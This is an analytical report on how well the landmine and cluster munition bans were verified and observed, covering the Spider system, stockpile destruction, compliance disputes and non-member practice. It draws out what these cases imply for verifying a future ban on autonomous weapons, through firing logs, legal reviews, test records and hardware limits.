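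The original design also had a "battlefield override" that let a disturbed tripwire fire the grenade directly, without anyone's approval. The launcher, grenade and wire were the same in both modes, and the setting changed only whether the signal from the wire went to a person first.

The military argued for the override because an operator might be dead, overwhelmed or out of contact when a unit most needed protection. American policy at the time allowed victim-activated mines if they destroyed or deactivated themselves, and the United States had not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so the Army saw no legal obstacle to having both modes.

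Human Rights Watch objected in 2005 that the override would turn Spider into a banned anti-personnel mine. Campaigners did not object to the operator-fired mode. In 2006 Senators Patrick Leahy and Arlen Specter introduced a bill to stop the government buying weapons "designed to be victim-activated". The bill did not become law, but the Army later dropped the override and fielded Spider with an operator in control.

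The critics had the better reading of the treaty. A Spider with the override is "designed to be exploded" by a person's presence or contact in one of its two modes, and Article 2 makes no exception for a weapon that can also work in another way. Members may keep Claymores, which can also work in two ways, but a Claymore becomes victim-activated only when soldiers fit a separate tripwire mechanism, which a government can remove from its depots. A Spider with the override leaves the factory with everything it needs for victim activation.

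The Army's decision also shows that an operator-fired system was good enough for it to field, but not that the override had no military value. The override would have let Spider keep killing after the enemy cut its communications link. Sauer raises the same problem when he asks whether his imaginary mine should make itself inoperable in that situation.

The decision was a policy choice, so a later government can reverse it without leaving a treaty. After the president rescinded an earlier memorandum on anti-personnel mines, the Department of War (the Pentagon) issued an interim landmine policy. The policy refers to the "critical warfighting capabilities" of area-denial systems, which include Spider.

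### When an update changes the category

Spider's designers had to connect a tripwire to a grenade before a setting could make the weapon victim-activated. Many drones, by contrast, already carry all the parts that autonomous attack requires, including a camera, a processor, a guidance system and a warhead. The software may now only keep the drone pointed at a vehicle that its operator has marked, but an update could let the drone search for vehicles and attack them unaided. Because the update changes no parts, inspecting the hardware would not reveal it.

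Suppose a government says its drones always need an operator's approval to attack. This could be true because the software has no autonomous mode, because it has one locked by a password, or because commanders have ordered crews not to use it. Under paragraph 25's capability test, drones in the last two cases should count as autonomous, since they can already attack without an operator. The first case is harder to classify. If the army keeps the missing mode as a file it can install in an hour, calling the drone incapable of autonomy makes little practical sense. But counting every drone that could run such software would cover a large share of all armed drones, which governments would be unlikely to accept.

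The American directive partly addresses this. When officials decide whether a weapon needs senior review, they have to treat one with "both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation" as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from that review only if it has no mode in which its designers intended it to act autonomously. A later version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or targets are substantially different. If the rule on modes had covered Spider, the override would have counted even when it was switched off. But the directive excludes mines, and it refers to how a weapon is "intended" to function, so it would not cover a capability that the designers did not plan.

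The ICRC's lawyers would require a new legal review whenever a change affects how a weapon selects or engages targets, including changes the software makes by itself through machine learning. This is a sensible rule for an army that wants to comply, because it applies even if nobody announces a new model, but the army has to notice the change. Machine learning can also alter a weapon's behaviour after an attack has begun, when it is too late for a review. The lawyers conclude that weapons that can change in this way would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

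The ICRC's proposed ban covers autonomous weapons "designed or used" to be triggered by people, so it handles a two-mode weapon better than a test of design or use alone would. A Spider with the override would come under "designed" even if nobody ever switched the override on, provided that paragraph 25 covers such devices. A drone built to attack tanks would come under "used" once soldiers loaded a profile for people. Until then, the ban would not cover the drone, even if the army had the profile ready on a memory card. To close that gap, drafters would have to prohibit developing or possessing the profile, which is a file rather than a weapon.

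## What was destroyed, who checked, and what could be checked in software?

Members of the two treaties have destroyed nearly all the stocks they declared, although neither treaty set up an inspectorate. Mines and cluster munitions fill depots, and an army needs trucks, furnaces and money to get rid of them. But software can be copied in seconds, and nobody can prove they have deleted the last copy.

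### What members destroyed

By late 2025, members of the Mine Ban Treaty had destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Ninety-four members had finished destroying their stockpiles. Sri Lanka was the most recent to finish, in October 2021, the ICBL told a meeting of members in December 2025. Another 67 members had never owned any mines, according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

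Article 4 gives each member four years to destroy its stockpile and allows no extension. Several members were late, three of them by a long time. The Greek and Ukrainian stocks below are the ones Human Rights Watch reported in mid-2024.

| Member | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Belarus | 1 March 2008 | Finished in 2017 |
| Greece | 1 March 2008 | Still held 325,413 mines |
| Ukraine | 1 June 2010 | Still held 3,364,433 mines |

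Belarus and Ukraine inherited millions of PFM mines from the Soviet Union. Nobody can safely disarm these small plastic mines, which contain liquid explosive and give off toxic gas when they burn. Belarus could not destroy its 3.4 million until the European Union paid for a special plant. Its delay was mostly due to a lack of money and the mines' hazardous chemistry, and there is little reason to think it wanted to keep them.

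Greece has less of an excuse for missing its deadline, although an explosion in October 2014 killed 15 people at a Bulgarian plant that had been dismantling its mines. Ten years later Greece began sending the rest to Croatia. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Stockpile Destruction and Mines Retained to the Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) reports that more than 100,000 had arrived by June 2025 and 35,000 had been destroyed. The transfers then paused and resumed. In December 2025 Greece told the other members that the last mines would leave the country by 29 February 2026, although 2026 is not a leap year, and that the Croatian company would destroy them by the end of March 2027, nineteen years after the deadline.

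The other members could do little except complain. An official treaty paper (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2025) describes Greece and Ukraine as "in non-compliance", but the treaty sets no penalty for that. Even so, the two countries' remaining mines make up only about 6 percent of all the mines that members have destroyed or still have to destroy.

The cluster treaty is more lenient, giving members eight years and letting them request extensions of up to four years each, as Bulgaria and Peru did. Members have now destroyed every cluster munition they declared, about 1.49 million of them containing 179 million submunitions, according to Cluster Munition Monitor. Peru finished last, in December 2023. Extensions are useful because a government has to explain its delay and present a plan to get one. A mine treaty member that misses its deadline is immediately in breach and has no further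 deadline to meet.

Both totals rely on governments' own declarations. They show that members destroyed the stocks they declared, and outsiders have to infer that no member hid any. That inference is fairly strong, because hidden mines are useful only if soldiers lay them, and mines in the ground tend to be found. But the members were the states most willing to disarm, so their record is a poor guide to how well an uninspected ban would work with reluctant states.

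### Mines kept for training

Article 3 lets members keep some mines to develop and teach methods of finding and clearing them. The number must not exceed the "minimum number absolutely necessary", but the drafters set no figure. Delegates at Oslo talked of hundreds or thousands of mines, not tens of thousands.

Landmine Monitor counted 62 treaty members that kept live mines for training in late 2025. Bangladesh and Finland each had more than 12,000, and another 21 members each had more than 1,000. It is hard to see why any training school needs 12,000, since many trainers now use inert copies and Angola got rid of its last 511 live mines in 2024. Finland has since left the treaty, so it no longer has to justify keeping its mines.

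The exemption is a weak point because members decide for themselves how many mines they need. But they must report how many they have kept and what they did with them. If a government reports the same 5,000 mines for ten years and no use of them, everyone can see that it is not training with them.

### How members check on each other

Each member sends the UN Secretary-General a report within 180 days of joining and then every April. Under Article 7, the reports must include the number and type of mines in stock, the lot numbers if possible, the location of mined areas, the progress of destruction, and the technical features of each type the country has made, with photographs to help deminers. Anyone can read the reports, so a researcher can compare this year's figures with last year's, or with mines found in the ground.

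Some members report late or not at all. In June 2025 Human Rights Watch was still asking Tuvalu to send its report and confirm that it had no mines, though nobody suspects it of stockpiling them.

If one member suspects another, Article 8 offers a series of steps:

1. It sends a request for clarification through the Secretary-General, and the other government has 28 days to reply.
2. If the reply is missing or unsatisfactory, it can take the matter to the next meeting of members, or ask for a special meeting, which takes place if a third of the members agree.
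3. The meeting can send a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts by a majority vote. The accused government can also invite one without any vote.
4. The experts may stay in the country for up to 14 days, and at any one site for up to seven.
5. The meeting considers their report and may ask the government to put things right by a certain date.

Under the landmine treaty, the accused government must let the experts into places under its control where they might find relevant facts, but it may make arrangements to protect sensitive equipment and information. This exception hardly matters for landmines, which contain few secrets. The cluster munition treaty kept the earlier steps of the process but left out the fact-finding mission.

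Governments have mostly avoided the formal procedure because a request for clarification is close to a public accusation. They preferred to talk quietly, and in 2014 they set up a small committee of members to do so. The committee's June 2025 paper, also from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2025), is mostly a record of letters sent, replies received and conversations continued.

Campaigners do much of the checking. The ICBL founded Landmine Monitor in the late 1990s because the treaty had no inspectors. Its researchers compare the official reports with news, hospital records, clearance data and interviews, and ask governments about the discrepancies. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data* (2026), published in June, covered 40 countries. It did not yet break down casualties by type of device, and its numbers were due to be revised as more reports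 came in. The Monitor has no right to enter depots, so it is much better at detecting use than possession.

### Why chemical weapons have inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by contrast, requires members to declare their stocks and factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Its inspectors visited the depots, counted the shells and watched the members destroy them. The United States finished destroying the last declared stock in July 2023. Inspectors also make routine visits to civilian chemical plants. A member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

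Germany wanted something closer to this for landmines and hosted a meeting on verification in April 1997. Other governments replied that the treaty's purpose was humanitarian and that inspecting every ammunition depot would be expensive and delay the ban. The two sides compromised on Article 8.

The compromise was defensible because a country gains little by cheating on a mine ban. A few thousand hidden mines would not decide a war, while a few tonnes of hidden nerve agent can kill many people in a morning. Autonomous weapons may be closer to chemical weapons in this respect. An army could secretly keep software that lets 50,000 drones attack without operators and install it at the start of a war, leaving an enemy that had obeyed the ban no time to catch up. If so, a ban on autonomous weapons would need stronger verification than the mine ban did.

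Chemical weapons inspectors can swab a wall and identify traces of sarin years later, but a swab can't show what a processor was once programmed to do. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for chemicals with lawful uses is a more promising model. Under that rule, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Inspectors therefore don't have to establish intent directly, because they can ask a dye factory why it has far more of an ingredient than it needs. Drones might be treated similarly if armies declared how many operators and control stations they had. Inspectors would at least have reason to question an army with 50,000 armed drones and 200 trained pilots, though drones that fly once and explode need far fewer pilots than there are drones.

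### Yemen, Izium and the Thai-Cambodian border

Yemen declared in 2002 that it had destroyed its stockpile. During the uprising of 2011, soldiers of its Republican Guard laid mines around their camps at Bani Jarmooz, near the capital. Journalists and Human Rights Watch documented the mines and the injuries they caused to villagers. In November 2013 the prime minister's office admitted a "violation", and the government promised the other treaty members an investigation, clearance and help for the victims. War prevented most of this. The evidence was good enough to bring a confession, but it helped that a new government had by then replaced the one whose troops laid the mines. The case also shows that a declaration does not prove a stockpile is gone, since soldiers still had mines nine years after Yemen said it had destroyed them.

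In the second case, rockets scattered PFM mines in and around the Ukrainian city of Izium in 2022, while Russian forces occupied it. After the Russians left, Human Rights Watch researchers interviewed more than 100 people there, found mines and rocket parts in nine areas, and confirmed 11 civilian casualties. The mines had landed near places where Russian troops were staying, which suggested that Ukrainian forces had used them. Ukraine's defence ministry replied that it respected its obligations and that, until the war was over, it would not discuss the weapons its army used.

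That is strong circumstantial evidence, but the treaty's members have made no finding. In June 2025, nearly three years later, the compliance committee could report only its "sustained engagement" with Ukraine about alleged use and possible transfers of mines. Physical evidence is also limited here, because investigators could easily identify a mine without knowing whose it was. Both armies inherited PFM mines from the Soviet Union, and Human Rights Watch said in 2025 that it could not establish where the ones being dropped by drones had come from.

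On 24 July 2025, Thailand wrote to the Secretary-General, accusing Cambodia of breaking the ban on use and asking it for clarification under Article 8, according to Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). No one had gone this far over Yemen or Ukraine, and this was apparently the first time any member had formally used the procedure. Mines had injured Thai soldiers on patrol along the disputed border, and Thailand said Cambodian troops had recently laid them.

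A month later the Thai ambassador showed the Secretary-General a video. According to Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), it showed Cambodian soldiers handling PMN-2 mines, a Soviet type that explodes when stepped on, and demonstrating how to arm and lay them. Cambodia replied that the mines were old. The Nation's *Sihasak slams Cambodia, saying its explanations are unacceptable over newly planted landmines* reported the Thai foreign minister's complaint that Cambodia had never addressed the specific incidents.

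Cambodia's defence had some basis, because the border is among the most heavily mined places in the world and fighters laid PMN-2 mines there decades ago. The dispute is about the age of the minefield. Deminers can examine the casing, the soil above it and any roots around it, but plastic lasts well, and somebody could dig up an old mine and lay it again. The video is better evidence of intent, if an independent expert can confirm when and where the soldiers filmed it. A fact-finding mission could have examined all this, and it would have been far more useful in the first weeks than after two rainy seasons.

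The case reached the members' meeting in December 2025. By then seven Thai soldiers had been killed or hurt, according to The Nation's *Thailand tells Ottawa Convention meeting that Cambodia violated landmine ban*, and another mine had exploded two weeks after the two governments signed a peace declaration in Kuala Lumpur. In a statement published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Thailand asked the Secretary-General to use his good offices to set up an independent mission. Thailand argued that this would "depoliticize" the matter, according to the version in its Public Relations Department's *Evidence Confirms Landmines along Thai-Cambodian Border Were Newly Planted by Cambodia*.

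Fighting broke out again that same month. In June 2026 a Cambodian official restated the country's "unwavering commitment" to the treaty and its plan to release all known mined land by 2030, The Star reported in *Cambodia reiterates support for mine ban treaty* (2026). In September Cambodia in turn accused Thailand of leaving submunitions on Cambodian soil in attacks in July and December 2025. Its deminers had identified M42, M46 and M85 submunitions, which it blamed for ten casualties, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Urges International Support to Clear Thai-Dropped M-Series Cluster Bomb Remnants* (2026). Thailand has not joined the cluster treaty, so Cambodia could not use the treaty's procedures, but it could still point to the duds publicly as evidence.

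In all three cases, people argued about who had used the weapon and when, but nobody disputed what it was. Investigators had physical evidence they could photograph.

### What an autonomous strike leaves behind

A drone that chooses its own target leaves the same crater as one whose pilot chose the target. The wreckage may include a camera and a capable processor, but piloted drones also carry these, to navigate and to keep tracking a target after the pilot has marked it. A hospital can record that a patient has blast injuries from a drone, and the Monitor's researchers could count such patients, but the injuries don't show whether a person was watching when the drone struck.

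Radio evidence helps only a little. If listeners pick up no control signal before a strike, the drone may have been operating autonomously, or a pilot may have steered it through an optical fibre that it unrolled in flight. Fibre found at the site suggests a pilot, but a drone with a fibre can also carry software that attacks without a pilot.

The most informative find would be a drone that crashed without exploding. Engineers could copy its memory and look for software that searches for targets, unless its makers had encrypted the memory or set it to erase itself. Finding such software could prove that the drone had the capability, which is the test in paragraph 25 of the Expert Group's report, but not that the drone had used it. The finder would usually be the enemy, and the owner would say that the enemy had planted the software, which is much easier to fake than a mine's pressure plate.

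Outsiders may occasionally catch a violator, but an honest government has almost no way to prove its compliance with outside evidence. It would have to open its own records or accept limits that others can see.

### Firing logs

A useful log would record the time and place of each attack, the software version, the target profile, what the sensors detected and every command an operator gave. The army could then answer the question that it can't answer from the wreckage alone.

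The army writes the log and can rewrite it. Cryptography solves part of this problem. A standard formula can compute a hash from any file, which is a short string of characters that changes completely if somebody alters a single character of the file. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the contents. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, changing an old entry changes every later hash. The army can send the latest hash to an outside body every day without revealing anything about its operations. If an investigation follows, the army hands over the log, and the investigators recompute the hash and compare it with the one the outside body received.

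The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a system of this kind in 2013. Armies would record each engagement, including what the operator saw and did, and keep the recordings to themselves. A treaty organisation would hold only hashes of the recordings and could later ask to inspect particular cases.

This would prove to an outsider that a log is the one the army made at the time, but not that it is accurate or complete. Software could write "operator approved" after every strike, or an army could leave its autonomous drones out of the system. Investigators might discover an omitted drone if they found wreckage with a serial number that matched no entry.

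A worse problem is that armies want autonomy mainly for when the enemy jams the radio link. A drone that attacks without a link cannot send back its log, and if it is a munition, the impact destroys its memory. Records are therefore most likely to be missing for the strikes where they are most needed. Armies could reduce the gap by logging each drone's software and settings just before launch, which would show what the drone was able to do but not what it did.

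Logs are useful within an army even if there is no treaty and no outsider sees them. A commander can use them to find out why a drone hit a bus, and a military prosecutor can use them to tell a crew's mistake from a software fault.

### Legal reviews

Additional Protocol I requires its members to carry out a legal review of new weapons, in which military lawyers consider how a weapon works and whether troops can use it lawfully. The resulting document can prove to a minister or a court that somebody asked the right questions before the army bought the weapon, but other governments learn very little from it because they hardly ever see it.

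Governments have become somewhat more open about their methods. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a March 2025 meeting in Geneva, the third Australia had convened on the subject, at which officials voluntarily described how their countries review autonomous weapons. Knowing that a country has a thorough procedure is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't tell outsiders what the lawyers concluded about a given drone. The Expert Group's December 2025 draft encouraged only a "voluntary exchange" of practices, subject to national security and to commercial restrictions on companies' information (GGE on LAWS).

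Procurement may be a better place to apply pressure. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told delegates in March 2026 that when an army buys a weapon, it specifies how people will interact with it and carries out the legal review and technical checks, according to an event notice from UNODA (2026). In some countries, auditors and parliaments can also demand to see the purchase contract. If the contract requires a mode that attacks without an operator, it is strong evidence that the army wanted one.

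### Test records

Tests can show how often a system mistakes a tractor for a tank on the test range, but the error rate may be different in actual use. Hard ground at the test sites hid many of the M85 submunition's failures. Clear weather and a range without civilian traffic might similarly hide the failures of a drone that recognises vehicles.

Rare errors are also hard to rule out by testing. If a system's true error rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* tests without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is no higher than *p*, a tester needs that chance to be 5 percent or less, which requires about 3/*p* tests without an error. Three hundred such tests are enough to show an error rate below 1 percent, but showing the rate of one false alarm in a million that Sauer mentions when discussing his imaginary mine would take three million.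 No army will run three million trials with real buses, so it would have to rely on simulations, and an outsider would then have to trust the simulator.

The record also applies only to the software that was tested. A hash can show whether a particular drone has that version, but only if the army lets somebody read the drone's memory. Test records could therefore persuade an ally that is buying the weapon and can run its own trials. They would be much less likely to persuade a rival, which would suspect that the army had shown it one version and fielded another.

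Tests also cannot prove that a drone has no autonomous mode, although a single successful test can prove that it has one. Inspectors might fly the drone a thousand times and never see it attack unprompted, because the mode is locked or not yet installed.

### Limits on visible hardware

Physical limits come closest to what worked in the cluster munition treaty, whose drafters chose properties an inspector can count or weigh. These limits could be of two kinds.

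Drafters could require a part that prevents autonomous firing. For example, a drone's warhead might need an electrical signal that only a separate radio receiver, unconnected to the camera's processor, could supply. An inspector could open a sample of drones and trace the wires. If the circuit were simple enough to contain no software, the inspection would give even a rival good evidence that those drones needed a human signal to explode. But soldiers could bypass the circuit with a soldering iron, and they would be tempted to as soon as the enemy started jamming the radio signal. Spider shows why such an override is attractive, although its override was only a setting.

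The other approach is to limit the damage a weapon could do, since outsiders cannot check its software. A munition that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and has power for ten minutes can reach at most about 17 kilometres. With power for two hours, it could reach 200 kilometres, and the area within its range would be 144 times as large. Drafters could limit the endurance, warhead size or number of munitions per launcher for any weapon that carries a target-recognition camera. Anyone with a captured example could check such limits without the owner's help.

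The objection to physical limits is that they would also cover drones that a pilot controls throughout, which are lawful and which armies now buy in enormous numbers. The cluster treaty also banned whole classes of munition on physical grounds, but its members thought those weapons did more harm than good, and few governments think that of long-range drones. This makes it hard to get governments to accept physical limits, even though such limits are easy to verify. Governments find it easier to make promises about software, which nobody can verify.

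A workable arrangement would probably combine some physical limits on munitions that wander over large areas with logs that armies commit to in advance, so that there are records to open later. Investigators could still check far less than chemical weapons inspectors can.

### What the 2026 text lost

One paragraph of the December 2025 draft resembled the older treaties. States would "refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Under an exception clearly based on Article 3 of the Mine Ban Treaty, they could keep a few for training and to develop countermeasures, but only "in the minimum quantity necessary", and would have to destroy them afterwards.

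This became paragraph 34 of the summer draft, which In den Bosch removed on 3 September. According to the UN transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, and that "should" would have been worse because it might weaken duties states already had. He suggested that the matter could return in negotiations on an instrument. Belgium also regretted the deletion, and Armenia regretted that the text did not address transfers or the risk of weapons falling into the wrong hands.

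Losing paragraph 34 weakened the text, but less than it seems. The mine treaty requires a government to destroy objects that fit a description, whatever the government thinks of them. Paragraph 34 would have applied only to weapons that nobody can use in compliance with humanitarian law, and no defence ministry will declare that it owns any. Governments would therefore have had no inventories to report and nothing to destroy in front of witnesses. The text did lose the principle that possession matters as well as use. To make that principle effective, the drafters would have to attach it to a category that a ministry can recognise in its own depots without confessing to a crime.

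References to traceability stayed in the text for less time. Traceability means being able to reconstruct afterwards which people, data and software led to a strike. The word is not in the December draft. By July 2026, paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and the ICRC (2026) supported it. On 3 September, In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not consider the terms in paragraph 39 agreed legal language. He kept the paragraph because it mattered to many others, and added explanations of what the terms required. Human Rights Watch found none of the four words in the adopted report, so they were apparently removed in the last day and a half.

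This deletion may matter more in practice, because traceability was the closest the text came to requiring firing logs. Unlike paragraph 34, it did not depend on anyone admitting to an unlawful weapon. The December draft also asked states for "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report possible violations, but investigators will have little evidence without a record of what the software did.

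However, nobody had proposed showing the records to outsiders. On the last day, according to the United Nations, Türkiye's delegate said for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. If the drafters restore traceability in 2027 or 2028 without specifying who may see the records, only the army that fired the weapon will be able to check why it fired.

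## How far did the norms hold among states that never joined?

States outside the two treaties have no reports to file or deadlines to meet, so the bans could influence them only through trade, allies and embarrassment. The bans seem to have had some effect for about twenty years. Non-members almost stopped selling anti-personnel mines, most stopped laying them, and the last American maker of cluster munitions stopped producing them. Much of this has reversed since 2022.

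A state outside a treaty may follow some of its norms and ignore others, so it makes sense to track use, production, transfer and public justification separately. China is not known to have laid mines in recent decades but has never promised to stop making them, while Myanmar's army lays them every year but is not known to export them. Public justification shows whether a government accepts the norm at all, because a government that denies using a weapon concedes that others would be right to condemn its use, while one that openly defends the weapon is disputing the ban.

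### The record on mines

Since 1999, Landmine Monitor has tracked which governments lay anti-personnel mines. These counts from selected editions exclude treaty members accused of using them.

| Edition | Governments using mines |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 15 |
| 2009 | 2 (Myanmar, Russia) |
| 2010 | 1 (Myanmar) |
| 2011 | 3 (Israel, Libya, Myanmar) |
| 2015 and 2016 | 3 (Myanmar, North Korea, Syria) |
| 2017 | 2 (Myanmar, Syria) |
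| 2018 to 2021 | 1 (Myanmar) |
| 2022 and 2023 | 2 (Myanmar, Russia) |
| 2024 and 2025 | 4 (Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia) |

The fall from fifteen governments to one is impressive, but a count of governments doesn't show how heavily each one uses mines. Russia counts as one government whether its troops lay a hundred mines or contaminate large parts of Ukraine. ReliefWeb's *More Landmine Casualties Reported as Countries Convene for Ban Treaty Meeting* (2024) calls the Russian campaign an unprecedented case of a non-member laying mines inside a member's territory. In Myanmar, both the army and the militias fighting it use mines widely. The New Indian Express reported that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 1,891 people there in 2025, more than in any other country.

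More than fifty countries once made anti-personnel mines. In late 2025, ICBL-CMC listed twelve countries as producers, none of them party to the Mine Ban Treaty. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing mines, and the other eight were listed because they had not promised to stop permanently.

Trade fell the most. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the treaty with a "virtual end to transfers", though several large exporters had limited their sales before governments adopted it. The United States stopped exporting in 1992, and Russia, China and India had announced limits by 1996. The treaty may have helped these restrictions last.

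| | Use | Production | Transfer | Public position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None on a large scale since 1991 | None since 1997 | Stopped in 1992, resumed in 2024 | Defends mines that destroy themselves |
| Russia | Extensive in Ukraine since 2022 | Active | Officially stopped in 1994, but Russian mines reached Libya around 2020 | Treats a ban as a distant goal |
| China | None known in recent decades | Not renounced | Limited since 1996 | Has voted for UN resolutions backing the treaty |
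| India | Mass laying in 2001–02 | Active | Moratorium since 1996 | Would accept a ban once it has alternatives |
| Pakistan | Mass laying in 2001–02 | Not renounced | Banned by national law | Says it needs mines on its border with India |
| Myanmar | Every year since at least 1999 | Active | None known | Has voted for recent UN resolutions |

Myanmar's army both produces and lays mines, as Burma News International's *Myanmar records world’s highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor* reported. The country's UN votes conflict with that conduct, but the diplomat who casts them stayed loyal to the civilian government that the army overthrew in 2021, so they are not evidence of what the generals accept. China's votes are better evidence, because the government that casts them also commands the army, but China gives up little by voting this way while it has no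 need to lay mines.

### How American mine policy changed

In 2014 the Obama administration announced that the United States would no longer produce or acquire anti-personnel mines, or use them outside the Korean peninsula. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that a presidential directive formalized this policy in 2016. The Korean exception matched one of the demands American negotiators had failed to win at Oslo in 1997.

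President Trump's first administration cancelled the Obama-era policy in January 2020. According to FCNL (2021), a Quaker lobby group, its replacement allowed the armed forces to develop, produce and use anti-personnel mines with no geographic limits, and regional military commanders could authorise their use without going to civilian leaders. President Biden's administration restored the Obama-era limits in June 2022 (Kimball and Gordaneer, 2022). In a statement quoted by Janes, the White House promised to align American policy outside Korea with "key provisions of the Ottawa Convention".

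The Biden administration broke its own ban on transferring anti-personnel mines in November 2024, when it promised them to Ukraine as part of a $275 million aid package (The Moscow Times, 2024). Officials said Russian tactics had changed, with soldiers on foot now leading attacks. A second transfer followed in December. Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that the administration called both transfers a "limited exception" to the ban. Ukraine was a treaty member and had promised never to acquire the mines that the United States was supplying.

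On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the geographic limits again. His memorandum (Department of War, 2025) lets regional commanders approve the use of mines and notify him afterwards. It stops the destruction of stocks unless the mines are unsafe or no longer work, and it orders a review to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days. It describes mines as a "force multiplier" that channels enemy troops into the path of heavier weapons and lets a smaller force hold its ground.

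The policy still forbids mines that stay active indefinitely. Every mine must destroy itself within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates it. This applies even to mines laid by hand inside a marked and guarded field, where the CCW's 1996 protocol would allow longer-lived ones. The department may keep persistent mines for training deminers, but only the "minimum number absolutely necessary", a phrase that also appears in Article 3 of the Mine Ban Treaty.

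Every president since George W. Bush, who adopted it in 2004, has kept the limit on how long mines stay active. The limit is stricter than the law that binds the United States, but it comes from the American position at Oslo, where the other governments rejected it as a substitute for a ban. The treaty's own principle, that no one should use a victim-activated mine however briefly it stays active, has been part of American policy only under presidents who agreed with it.

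American forces have apparently not used anti-personnel mines on any scale through all these changes.

### How the American limit on cluster munitions collapsed

In June 2008, weeks after the Dublin conference, the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, set the end of 2018 as the deadline for American forces to stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded. The Dublin conference had just refused to use this standard as a definition. Gates's policy was stricter than William Cohen's 2001 order because it covered the existing stockpile as well as new weapons.

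The replacements did not arrive in time. In November 2017, thirteen months before the deadline, the deputy defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, signed a policy that ended Gates's rule before its 1 percent limit had required anything of the army. The new policy let commanders keep using the old weapons until they had enough reliable ones, and it set no end date.

American production had already stopped for other reasons. Textron, which made the CBU-105 sensor-fuzed bomb, depended on foreign customers because the US Air Force had stopped buying it. The Saudi-led coalition used the bomb in Yemen from 2015, and investigators found that some of its explosive discs had failed to explode. The White House held up further deliveries to Saudi Arabia in May 2016. In August, Textron announced that it would end production, saying that the political climate made export approvals hard to get.

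In February 2022 the White House press secretary said that Russia's reported use of cluster munitions in Ukraine would potentially be a war crime. Seventeen months later President Biden sent Ukraine American cluster shells. His administration announced at least seven such transfers between July 2023 and October 2024, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. Officials put the shells' failure rate at no more than 2.35 percent, so Biden had to waive the 1 percent limit that Congress had set for exports. He and his officials still felt they had to justify breaking the norm. He called the choice very difficult, and they publicised Ukraine's promises to keep the shells out of cities and record where they fell.

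The second Trump administration has opposed the norm more openly. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the UN's yearly resolution supporting the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Only Russia also voted against it, while 138 states voted in favour, including 25 non-members of the convention, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of that year's Cluster Munition Monitor.

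The Pentagon had also found a new supplier in Israel. Mines Action Canada (2026), a member of the campaign coalition, reported that Israel has resumed producing cluster munitions under a three-year American contract signed in September 2025, after announcing in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped. The deal is worth at least $210 million and covers a new artillery shell, the XM1208, according to press reports cited in Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026). Human Rights Watch noted that American forces had not used cluster munitions in their own operations since 2009.

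The table below covers mid-2025 to mid-2026, except for the planned delivery to Ukraine, which the State Department disclosed in August 2026. The table draws on Handicap International's summary.

| | Use | Production | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Unverified reports from Iran | None new, but apparently planned | Buying from Israel; planned delivery of stocks in Türkiye to Ukraine |
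| Russia | Confirmed, in Ukraine | New | Received from North Korea |
| China | None reported | New | None reported |
| India | None reported | New | None reported |
| Pakistan | Unverified reports from Afghanistan | Not renounced | None reported |
| Myanmar | Confirmed | New | None reported |

Human Rights Watch (2026) also lists Iran, Thailand and Ukraine as users of cluster munitions in that period. None of the three belongs to the treaty, and nobody has confirmed that any member has used the weapons since governments adopted the treaty in 2008.

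The ban on producing cluster munitions held mainly among states that joined the treaty. Eighteen countries have stopped making the weapons, and all but Argentina have joined, according to UN News (2025). Some companies in non-member states also stopped, including Textron and the Israeli manufacturer. But their governments never promised not to resume production, and in Israel one large order was enough to restart it.

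### Did the bans cause the change?

In *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower argues that the mine ban changed the conduct of states outside it, and that a large group of smaller states can set a standard by which others judge even the most powerful. The ban gained authority because it built on principles that almost all governments already accepted, above all the duty to spare civilians. Non-members then found that using or selling mines harmed their diplomatic relations, and many changed their policies and the way they talked about the weapon, although the treaty did not bind them. The American restrictions of 2014 fit this argument well, because the administration presented them as steps towards the treaty.

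In *Emerging Customary Norms and Anti-Personnel Landmines* (2004), Richard Price, another political scientist, asked whether the ban was becoming customary law, which binds even states that never signed a treaty. Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. Price saw a ban emerging as custom, and he examined what states said about mines as well as what they did with them. A government that denies laying mines, or pleads special circumstances, strengthens the rule by acting as though it applies to that government.

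The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law was more cautious, finding no customary ban on anti-personnel mines but nearly universal agreement that governments should work towards eliminating them. Later events have made Price's prediction look less likely. In his memorandum, Hegseth claims a right to use mines anywhere in the world and offers no denial or excuse. Even if a customary ban formed, it probably wouldn't bind the United States, because the law exempts a state that persistently objected while the rule was forming.

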